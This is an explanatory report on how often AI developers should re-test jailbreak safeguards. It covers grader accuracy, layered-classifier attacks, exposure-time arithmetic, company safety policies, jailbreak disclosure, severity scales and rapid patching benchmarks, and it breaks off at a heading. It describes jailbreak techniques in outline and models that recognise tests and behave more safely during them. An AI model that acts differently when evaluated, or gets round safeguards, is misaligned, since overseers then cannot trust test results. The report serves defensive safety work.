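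Keeping the same grader doesn't fully solve the problem, because its accuracy depends on what it is grading. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. A new model version with a different writing style could therefore look safer than it is. New attacks can make a model look less safe than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. Some attacks scored well mainly by producing harmless answers that graders mistook for harmful ones. However, people had labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged. Those answers are harder to grade than average, and the sample can't show how many harmful answers graders miss.

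Rewriting the grader's instructions may not help either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI graders in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the graders were unlikely to follow a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned in training. The best protection is to store every answer from the launch test. The developer can then run a new grader on the old answers and have people label a sample from both tests, including answers the grader marked as harmless.

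#### Layers tested only as a whole

An overall result can stay the same while the safeguards behind it change. Suppose the invented developer tightens its classifier to remove 96% of the risk instead of 90%, while an update weakens refusals so that they remove 50% of the remaining risk instead of 80%. Together they still remove 98% of the risk, but an attacker who gets past the classifier now faces much weaker refusals.

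Tests with ordinary attacks can miss this weakness completely. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) protected an open-weight model with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The strongest standard attack they tried failed on every request in a clearly harmful set. An attack they designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of the requests, and a version prepared without access to the target succeeded on 33%. The conditions favoured the defence, since the classifiers blocked 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products.

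Against the model alone, the attack that broke the layered system was less effective than the standard attack, so a red team that chose its attack by testing on an unprotected model would have picked the wrong one. The model and classifiers were small, and the experiment had no account bans, which might have stopped an attacker who needed so many tries. Still, the result is good reason to distrust a 0% success rate from attacks that weren't designed for the system. A re-test should measure each layer with the others switched off, then the whole system, using at least some attackers who know how the layers work together.

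#### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may refuse more during the test, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer must defend, among other claims, the claim that the model does not do this. They consider it safe to assume in their example, partly because a model would need a reason to help novices cause harm and partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. The second reason weakens as models improve. A model may also behave this way without planning to, because it has learned to refuse requests that look like a benchmark.

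A developer can look for this by rewriting test requests to resemble real conversations, with the same typing errors, earlier messages and attached files, and comparing refusal rates. If the model refuses the original versions much more often, the developer should base its estimate on the realistic ones. The developer can also take a jailbreak that worked for a user, as shown in the logs, and run it in the test environment. If it repeatedly fails there, the test differs from the product in some way.

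## Deciding how often to re-test

How often a developer has to re-test its safeguards depends on how long they can stay broken before the year's risk exceeds the tolerance. For the invented model, the limit is about 11 days a year. A developer that tested only once a month would, on average, exceed that limit after a single universal jailbreak.

### How long safeguards can stay broken

Call the unsafeguarded risk *B* and the safeguards' effectiveness *E*. Suppose that universal jailbreaks defeat the safeguards completely for a fraction *q* of the year. While the safeguards work, they let through 1 − *E* of the risk, and while a jailbreak works, they let through all of it. Over the whole year:

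residual risk = *B* × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *E*) + *q*]

Setting this equal to the tolerance and solving for *q* gives the largest fraction of the year that the safeguards can be broken:

largest *q* = [(tolerance ÷ *B*) − (1 − *E*)] ÷ *E*

The part in square brackets is the headroom. If the unsafeguarded risk is 0.2, effectiveness is 98% and the tolerance is 0.01, the headroom is 3 percentage points and the largest *q* is 0.03 ÷ 0.98, or 3.1%, which is about 11 days.

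The limit shrinks quickly if either the model or its safeguards get worse:

| Unsafeguarded risk per year | Effectiveness while safeguards work | Days a year they can be broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0 |

Doubling the unsafeguarded risk cuts the time to a sixth. A developer whose model has become more capable since launch therefore needs to test more often, even if jailbreaks have not become more common.

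### From days broken to a test interval

If two universal jailbreaks appear each year, each can have an exposure time of 5.6 days, which includes the time to notice it and the time to fix it. If the developer tests at regular intervals and jailbreaks appear at random times, the average wait until the next test is half the interval. With weekly tests, the developer notices a jailbreak after 3.5 days on average, which leaves about two days to fix it.

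With monthly tests, a developer would take about 15 days on average to find a new jailbreak. Even if the developer fixed each one immediately, two jailbreaks a year would leave the safeguards broken for about 30 days, and the residual risk would be about 0.02, twice the tolerance.

The same arithmetic gives the longest interval for other cases, here rounded down to whole days:

| Universal jailbreaks per year | Fix takes 1 day | Fix takes 2 days | Fix takes 5 days |
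|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 18 days | 12 days |
| 2 | 9 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| 4 | 3 days | 1 day | No interval is short enough |

If the developer fixes each jailbreak a day sooner, it can wait two days longer between tests, because a jailbreak goes undetected for half the interval on average. If frequent tests are expensive, faster fixes may be the cheaper way to stay within the tolerance. With four jailbreaks a year and five-day fixes, even constant testing would not keep exposure within the tolerance, because the fixes alone take 20 days.

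The rate of two jailbreaks a year is invented. A real developer would have to estimate its own rate from bounty reports, red-team results and logs, and should probably start with a pessimistic guess for a new product.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that a test always detects a universal jailbreak if one exists. Suppose each test has only a chance *d* of detecting it, independently of earlier tests. The average time to notice becomes:

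average delay = test interval × (1/*d* − 1/2)

If *d* is 50%, weekly tests take 10.5 days to detect a jailbreak instead of 3.5. With two jailbreaks a year, the risk is then about 0.015, not counting the time needed to fix them. The delay could be longer in practice, because a test that misses a jailbreak one week will often miss it the next week for the same reason.

Since a fixed set of known attacks misses most new jailbreaks, a useful weekly test also has to look for new attacks on forums, in logs and through bounties. Even this search may miss some. Users kept one family of ChatGPT jailbreaks off Reddit for 142 days, more than 12 times the total time that the hypothetical model's safeguards can be broken in a year.

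Some of the other assumptions make the result too strict. The formula treats every attacker as having the jailbreak as soon as it exists, and account bans and monitoring as useless against it. If people who account for only a quarter of the risk ever get the jailbreak, the safeguards can stay broken for four times as long, about 45 days.

The formula also spreads the risk evenly over the year, which is too optimistic if attackers rush to use a jailbreak when it appears.

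Finally, the calculation is based on averages. If jailbreaks arrive at random at an average rate of two a year, about one year in three will have at least three. With weekly tests and two-day fixes, a year with three jailbreaks would have a residual risk of about 0.013. A developer that wants to stay within its tolerance even in bad years needs a shorter interval between tests.

### A safety case that allows a month

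Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer much longer, up to a month, to correct each problem. This time limit is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The argument relies on an "uplift model", which estimates how much an AI assistant adds to the risk that already exists without it.

For any situation, the uplift model calculates risk as:

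risk = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

For the safeguarded assistant, the success curve is the unguarded one, delayed by the time that people spend getting past the safeguards:

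*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + delay(*r*) = *p*(unsafeguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

In this equation, *r* is the number of requests answered so far, *Q* is the number a person can use per day, and the delay comes from the red team's evasion-cost curves. In the earlier example of 200 answers at ten a day, the attacker is therefore as likely to succeed after 80 days as they would have been after 20 days with an unguarded model.

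For the invented model, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, each has a 1% chance of success once they have all 200 answers, and nobody can succeed without the model. If all of them would keep going for 20 days, an unguarded model adds 20 × 1%, or 0.2 harms a year. If only 2% would keep going for 80 days, the safeguarded model adds 0.004 harms a year.

The paper's second equation has a misprint that anyone reusing it would need to correct. The equation is meant to give the risk with no assistant, but it contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards. With the equation as printed, the uplift could never be positive, because safeguards only slow attackers down, so every safeguarded assistant would seem to add no risk. The surrounding definitions show that the no-assistant curve belongs there.

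The uplift model also rests on strong assumptions about attackers, such as that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving people time. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative.

#### Three policies and a grace period

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the risk estimated from pre-launch tests is below the threshold. After launch, it evaluates the safeguards continuously, with a red team that can spend months on one approach. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

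Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation because a developer that tests only periodically has to guess how quickly attackers could get past the safeguards between tests. A bug bounty could provide continuous evaluation. It would also remove most of the waiting time from the earlier calculation, if people report what they find.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month grace period is arbitrary. It stands for a cautious estimate of how long a developer would need to notice and correct a problem. They expect developers to respond faster where they can, and recommend practising the response before launch.

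Since a grace period may give the developer a month to act, the evaluation also has to show that risk is below the threshold now and will stay below it for the coming month. The risk estimate has to include the possibility that the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether.

#### The simulation

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Attackers start their projects at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop having any effect. Attackers who are partway through a project keep their progress and continue as quickly as they would with an unguarded assistant. The researchers run the simulation many times and track the average risk.

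Risk starts rising soon after the jailbreak appears, but attackers still have work to do before they can succeed. In the published example, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that restricted access after one month would have acted in time, even if it had found no way to fix the safeguards.

The three-month figure depends on the example's parameters and is not an estimate for any real model. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

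The simulation also doesn't cover what happens after a fix, because its jailbreak stays in place once it appears. After a fix, people would keep any progress they had made while the jailbreak worked, so risk would not immediately return to its old level. Several short exposures could therefore add as much risk as one long one.

### Slow attacks and fast ones

A one-month response looks much riskier under the exposure-time formula than in the simulation. Two jailbreaks a year, each left open for 30 days, would put the invented model's risk at about 0.036, more than three times the tolerance. The results differ because the formula counts harm from the moment the safeguards fail, while attackers in the simulation must spend time before they can cause any.

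How long a jailbreak works matters because an attacker who needs answers over a long period loses access when the developer fixes it. In the invented model, someone starting from nothing needs 200 answers, which take 20 days to get. A jailbreak that works for 5.6 days gives them 56 of those answers, while one that works for 30 days lets them finish. A one-month grace period would therefore be too long for this model, even under the simulation's own assumptions.

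An attacker who expects a fix might try to collect all 200 answers on the first day. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain little from this, because they can use only a limited number of answers a day and spend the rest of their time on other work. This assumption seems reasonable for questions that arise only when something goes wrong mid-project, but it is less convincing for instructions that someone could save and read later. A developer relying on it should therefore check which of its test requests an attacker could make in advance.

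For some threats, an attacker needs only a few answers from the model. Someone who needs a single working piece of malicious code can get it within an hour of learning about a jailbreak. Even if the developer tested every day and took another day to fix each jailbreak, the average exposure time would be 36 hours. By then, the people most eager to use the jailbreak would already have what they wanted, and they would still have it after the fix.

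Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make for such threats, and they leave the problem open. No re-test schedule can solve it, because the harm may already be under way when the test runs. The developer instead has to make a universal jailbreak very unlikely, limit the capability to vetted customers, or remove it from the model.

A developer should therefore set a separate response time for each route to harm. A few weeks may be acceptable if the developer has evidence that attackers need months of help. If the developer doesn't know how long an attack takes, the exposure-time formula is the safer default.

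### Events that should trigger a re-test

Testing at fixed intervals is a backstop for problems that nobody notices. Many changes are visible as soon as they happen, and waiting for the next scheduled test prolongs the exposure. Word of the bypass that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 reached the US government within three days of launch, before a weekly test would have been due.

| Event | What it can change | When to test |
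|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes or sells a jailbreak | Time the safeguards are broken | The same day, using reworded versions as well as the original |
| The developer opens a new access route | Effectiveness on that route | Before the route opens |
| The developer updates the model | Unsafeguarded risk and effectiveness | Before release, with both capability and safeguard tests |
| Capability jumps because of a new tool or technique | Unsafeguarded risk, and so the control target | Within days, using the new tool or technique |
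| The developer changes a classifier or its threshold | Effectiveness and false positives | Before the change goes live |
| Someone causes or attempts serious harm with the model | Possibly all of these | At once, starting with the method recorded in the logs |

Three of these events, the launch of a new route, model version or classifier, are the developer's decisions. If the developer tests before launch, any failure it finds adds no exposure time. The developer can't schedule the other three events, so it needs someone whose job is to watch for them and who can order a test without waiting for a meeting.

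A capability jump also changes the test interval. If a new tool doubles the invented model's unsafeguarded risk, its safeguards can stay broken for at most 1.9 days a year, and weekly tests are no longer enough. The developer needs to repeat the capability test and recalculate the interval.

### What developers commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found that nine of twelve published company policies addressed how often the developer would evaluate its models. Those commitments have mostly concerned dangerous capabilities, and the policies are often much vaguer about how often safeguards will be tested.

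#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It must also describe the safeguards and their effectiveness, estimate the remaining risk, and disclose noteworthy changes to the safeguards since the last report. This version of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

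Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to produce the analysis. Both cases concern new or stronger models, so a universal jailbreak of an existing model would not by itself require an early analysis.

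The policy relies on red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess the threat of jailbreaks "continually", but sets no minimum frequency or response time for this work. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

Automation may make very frequent tests practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with the bounties it ran from April to September for biological-weapons classifiers. Its goal was for the system to match everything that the hundreds of bounty participants could find together, and it declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. A system that capable could run every day, whereas a human red team needs weeks.

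Anthropic's earlier intervals were for capability evaluations, which its 2023 policy required every three months. One round finished three days late, and the October 2024 policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says the extension was meant to avoid rushed, lower-quality attempts to draw out what a model can do.

The 2024 policy also required a full assessment when "effective compute", which counts both added computing power and better training methods, had grown more than fourfold. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had been passed. A defender of the policy replied in the discussion that the policy already amounted to an assessment at least every six months.

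#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, commits it to deciding every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. This commitment covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI can decide against an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exemption for unchanged capabilities does not work well for safeguards, because jailbreaks can raise a model's risk above the tolerance without changing its capabilities.

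A separate rule partly fills this gap. OpenAI promises to do a new risk assessment and make an appropriate update when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. A published universal jailbreak would presumably count too. But the rule applies only after someone has noticed a problem, and the main purpose of scheduled tests is to find problems.

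The framework also says that OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to think the model's risk has changed, but this is not a commitment. More usefully, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A developer could turn such a record into a list of events that trigger a re-test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company approaches severe risks, and it can go further than the law requires. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced this version, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. Releases are a natural time to test new models, but testing on that schedule gives little information about older models that customers still use.

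The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework's sections on safeguards for mostly not specifying how much assurance the company requires. Without a required level, nobody can calculate the headroom or derive a test interval from it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers whether to continue training a model, not models already on sale.

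#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind updates its safety cases and safeguards after release if monitoring shows a need, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The company also uses alert thresholds set below dangerous capability levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind evaluated more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

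Varying the interval this way is sensible because a model close to a dangerous level can cross it sooner than one far below it, and so needs more frequent tests. The same approach would work for safeguards, with an alert that shortens the interval when headroom falls below, say, two percentage points.

### Whether any interval comes from a risk calculation

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bases its current interval on a published risk calculation. When Anthropic doubled its interval in 2024, it cited the time good tests take rather than the risk that could build up between them. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues is closer to a risk calculation, but they chose the one-month period first and then checked it against an example.

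Industry guidance has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests that developers state how often they will assess risk, for example after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities, but it doesn't explain how to choose the interval. The invented model has room for only 2.5-fold growth in unsafeguarded risk, so if risk grew in proportion to capability, a developer that waited for a fourfold increase in capability would test too late.

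If six-monthly reviews were a developer's only tests, each universal jailbreak would go unnoticed for three months on average. Two such jailbreaks a year would raise the invented model's risk to about 0.1, ten times the tolerance. Companies with bounties and monitoring should do much better, so this is not an estimate of their actual risk. Outsiders can therefore tell little from the published interval about whether these companies meet a control target. They would also need to know how quickly the companies notice and fix jailbreaks between reports.

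Full reviews are still useful for detecting gradual decline, and a developer can also calculate how often to run them. Suppose it reserves half of its three-point headroom for universal jailbreaks and half for gradual decline. The fixed detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed about 0.6 percentage points more jailbreaks each month. If effectiveness fell at that rate, which is only a guess, the 1.5 points reserved for gradual decline would run out in two and a half months, and a review every six months would come too late.

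Dividing the headroom also halves the time safeguards can be broken, to 5.6 days a year. With two universal jailbreaks a year, each could last only 2.8 days, but weekly tests take 3.5 days on average to detect one. The developer would have to look for new jailbreaks every day or two, or launch with more headroom.

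## Detecting, rating and patching a jailbreak

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak for the invented model and shares it in a private chat group. If two such jailbreaks appear each year, each can stay open for 5.6 days before the year's risk exceeds the tolerance. A fairly quick response might look like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The jailbreak starts to circulate |
| 2 | An outside researcher sees it and reports it |
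| 2.5 | The developer's staff reproduce it and rate its severity |
| 3 | They add an interim block, which stops three-quarters of its use |
| 6 | A retrained classifier goes live and stops the rest |
| 20 | The developer closes the incident after two weeks of watching for variants |

The jailbreak works fully for three days and at a quarter strength for three more, which adds up to 3.75 days of exposure. Without the interim block the total would be six days, which is too long. Even with the block, the total would be 5.75 days if the report arrived two days later.

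### Finding out about it

A developer may spot a jailbreak in its own traffic, pay for it through a bounty or hear about it from an outsider. Stored conversations are useful even when the warning comes from elsewhere, because they show who used the jailbreak and since when. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data to research and mitigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that the policy has real downsides with customers. Thirty days of data is enough to date most of the exposures in this example, but not a jailbreak that a small group has kept secret for months.

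Spotting a new jailbreak in traffic is harder, because wording that got past the live classifier may also get past a later check. But the later check can use a slower, more expensive model and read the whole conversation, including the answers.

### Why outside reports get lost

Many researchers who find flaws in AI systems never report them, and others tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). Longpre and Appel called for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, bounties, and a centre that passes each report to every affected developer.

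More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, still found most channels closed or restrictive. Both know the problem at first hand. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They describe these options for someone with a jailbreak to report in August 2026:

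| Developer | Channel | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks (Fable 5) | Open to anyone | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement; researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty for accepted participants | Non-disclosure agreement that applies even after a fix; unpublished grading rules |
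| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty for accepted participants | Non-disclosure agreement for all prompts, answers, findings and communications; unpublished grading rules |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No stated process |
| Meta | None that they found | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

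In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Even FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at most developers, finds that companies dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and decide alone when to fix them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The OpenAI bounty they describe would not have covered it, because that bounty is limited to jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction. FAR.AI's test in July had not broken GPT-5.6 Sol, although it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. One competent tester can therefore miss a jailbreak that another finds, which is a good reason to keep a reporting channel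 open to everyone.

Google has defended its approach by arguing that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both are partly right, because a developer can usually block a reported jailbreak quickly, but making a model robust against attackers who adapt takes much longer. That longer work doesn't justify ignoring reports that would help developers block specific jailbreaks.

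Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. But an agreement that never expires also stops researchers from warning other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer the custom in software security, where researchers stay silent for a few months and then publish. They suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to companies leaving reports unanswered, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence, but they offer no direct evidence for this.

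Developers share some jailbreaks with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that covers jailbreaks among other weaknesses, and the Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Only member companies can take part, so the exchange does not help outside researchers or developers that have not joined.

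Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each model took to fix. Software has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but the tool depends on developers agreeing to take part. Published fix times would be especially useful for judging a control target, because exposure time is among the numbers outsiders most need and find hardest to estimate.

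### Reproducing the jailbreak

Before rating a report, staff need to find out whether the jailbreak works and how widely. Some reports are wrong or exaggerated, and companies sometimes dismiss real ones. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch. A test that both sides could inspect would be the best way to settle such a dispute.

Staff can't rule out a reported jailbreak after a few failed attempts. If they try it ten times and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). They should use the same product, settings and account type as the person who reported it, because a jailbreak that works in the real product may fail in a test environment.

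*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, so that an alarming request with a useless answer isn't mistaken for a serious breach. It also recommends testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, with security experts judging whether the result is dangerous.

Staff then need to know how widely the jailbreak works. They can try it on other kinds of harmful request, in longer conversations, through other access routes and on competitors' models. The results from competitors' models help staff decide whether to warn those companies and judge whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything new.

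### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

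Staff score the jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a level:

| Axis | What it rates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can already do it | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many offensive tasks |
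| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs once they know the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

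The total sets a minimum level, which staff may use their judgement to raise but never to lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine it with another unfixed jailbreak. This is a good rule for a company grading its own product, because commercial pressure mostly pushes ratings down. But the company still chooses the four scores, so it could keep the minimum low by scoring leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

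#### The same jailbreak at different times

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, the rating would have been severe because no other tool could find it. The same finding would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

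That is sensible for deciding which report to fix first, but for checking a control target it has the same weakness as the moving baseline in the section on growing capabilities. A jailbreak's rating can fall just because another company released a poorly protected model. Some released models are poorly protected. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. A developer whose tolerance uses a fixed baseline therefore needs its own estimate of how much risk a jailbreak adds, whatever the jailbreak's rating.

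#### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's draft proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate software flaws. CVSS mainly rates how severe a flaw is, and security teams often use a separate score to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. Anthropic's draft combines both in one total. A severe jailbreak known only to one researcher could therefore get the same total as a milder one that is widely available, even though the two need different responses. The secret jailbreak's rating could also rise within hours if it leaked. Staff should record all four component scores and rate the jailbreak again whenever one of them changes.

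CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion resemble Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which is new, records whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. This is useful because an agent can complete a harmful task that would otherwise require the attacker to understand and use many separate answers.

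In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). An industry-wide version would at least let people compare ratings across companies.

#### How fast the company must act

A severity level is most useful if it comes with a deadline. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

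The announcement gives no response time in hours for any class. The promise also applies only once a jailbreak is confirmed, so it doesn't limit how long Anthropic may take to reproduce and rate a report. That step took half a day in the timeline above, but if it had taken three days, the jailbreak would have stayed open too long.

The hypothetical developer could use the exposure limit to set its own deadlines. It would have 5.6 days for a universal jailbreak that every attacker can use, and longer for one that fewer attackers can use.

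### RapidResponseBench

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, the best-known test of quick patching. Other researchers had broken some of the best defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues asked whether a developer could accept that jailbreaks would appear and learn to block each new kind after seeing a few examples.

They used six published attack strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, Many-shot Jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Some rely on a fixed approach, and in others a second language model writes and revises the messages. They also made an altered version of each strategy to imitate attackers who adapt after a patch. The examples shown to the defences, the test of the original strategies and the test of the altered versions each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising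 them.

Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. They gave each defence between one and 25 successful examples of every jailbreak strategy. In a step they call "proliferation", a language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy, keeping the style of the jailbreak but changing the harmful request.

They compared five ways to use the examples and variants:

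| Defence | How it works | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Further training on jailbreaks, variants and harmless prompts | Best overall, on both original and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the jailbreak's wording | Strong on original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity classifier | A simple statistical model sorts prompts by numerical summaries of their text | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
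| Examples for the classifier | With each new request, the classifier sees the five most similar known jailbreaks | Lost less on altered attacks than the two methods above |
| Added instructions | A language model writes a reminder to append to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on original ones |

With one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% on average (more than 240-fold) and that of the altered versions by 93.6% (more than 15-fold). Text patterns also cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold.

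Most of the classifier's advantage came from the generated variants. Averaged over original and altered attacks, 12% of attacks succeeded without the variants and 1.3% succeeded with 1,000 per strategy. Using a stronger model to write the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut successful attacks by about 40%, and the trend was uneven. A developer with little time should probably generate more variants before looking for a better model to write them.

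These results suggest that text patterns are a reasonable interim block, because they are quick to deploy and work well against exact copies. The retrained classifier can replace them a few days later, when people have begun to reword the jailbreak.

#### Effect on harmless requests

All five defences blocked more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier had the smallest increase, partly because they reset its blocking threshold after training to match the original refusal rate.

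This part of the result is less reassuring than it looks. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the classifier had trained on prompts from the same collection. Peng and colleagues note that the classifier may partly have learned to recognize WildChat prompts. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contains few borderline requests, such as questions from security professionals, and those are the requests a new patch is most likely to block by mistake.

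#### What the benchmark leaves out

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the classifier screened only requests. Peng and colleagues also assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak by analysing stored conversations. Developers have to notice a jailbreak before they can patch it, and in practice this is one of the hardest steps.

The altered attacks were chosen in advance, so none were designed specifically to beat the patched classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the response worked might design attacks around it. They also warn against relying on quick patches alone when a single answer could cause serious harm.

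### Newer classifiers and newer attacks

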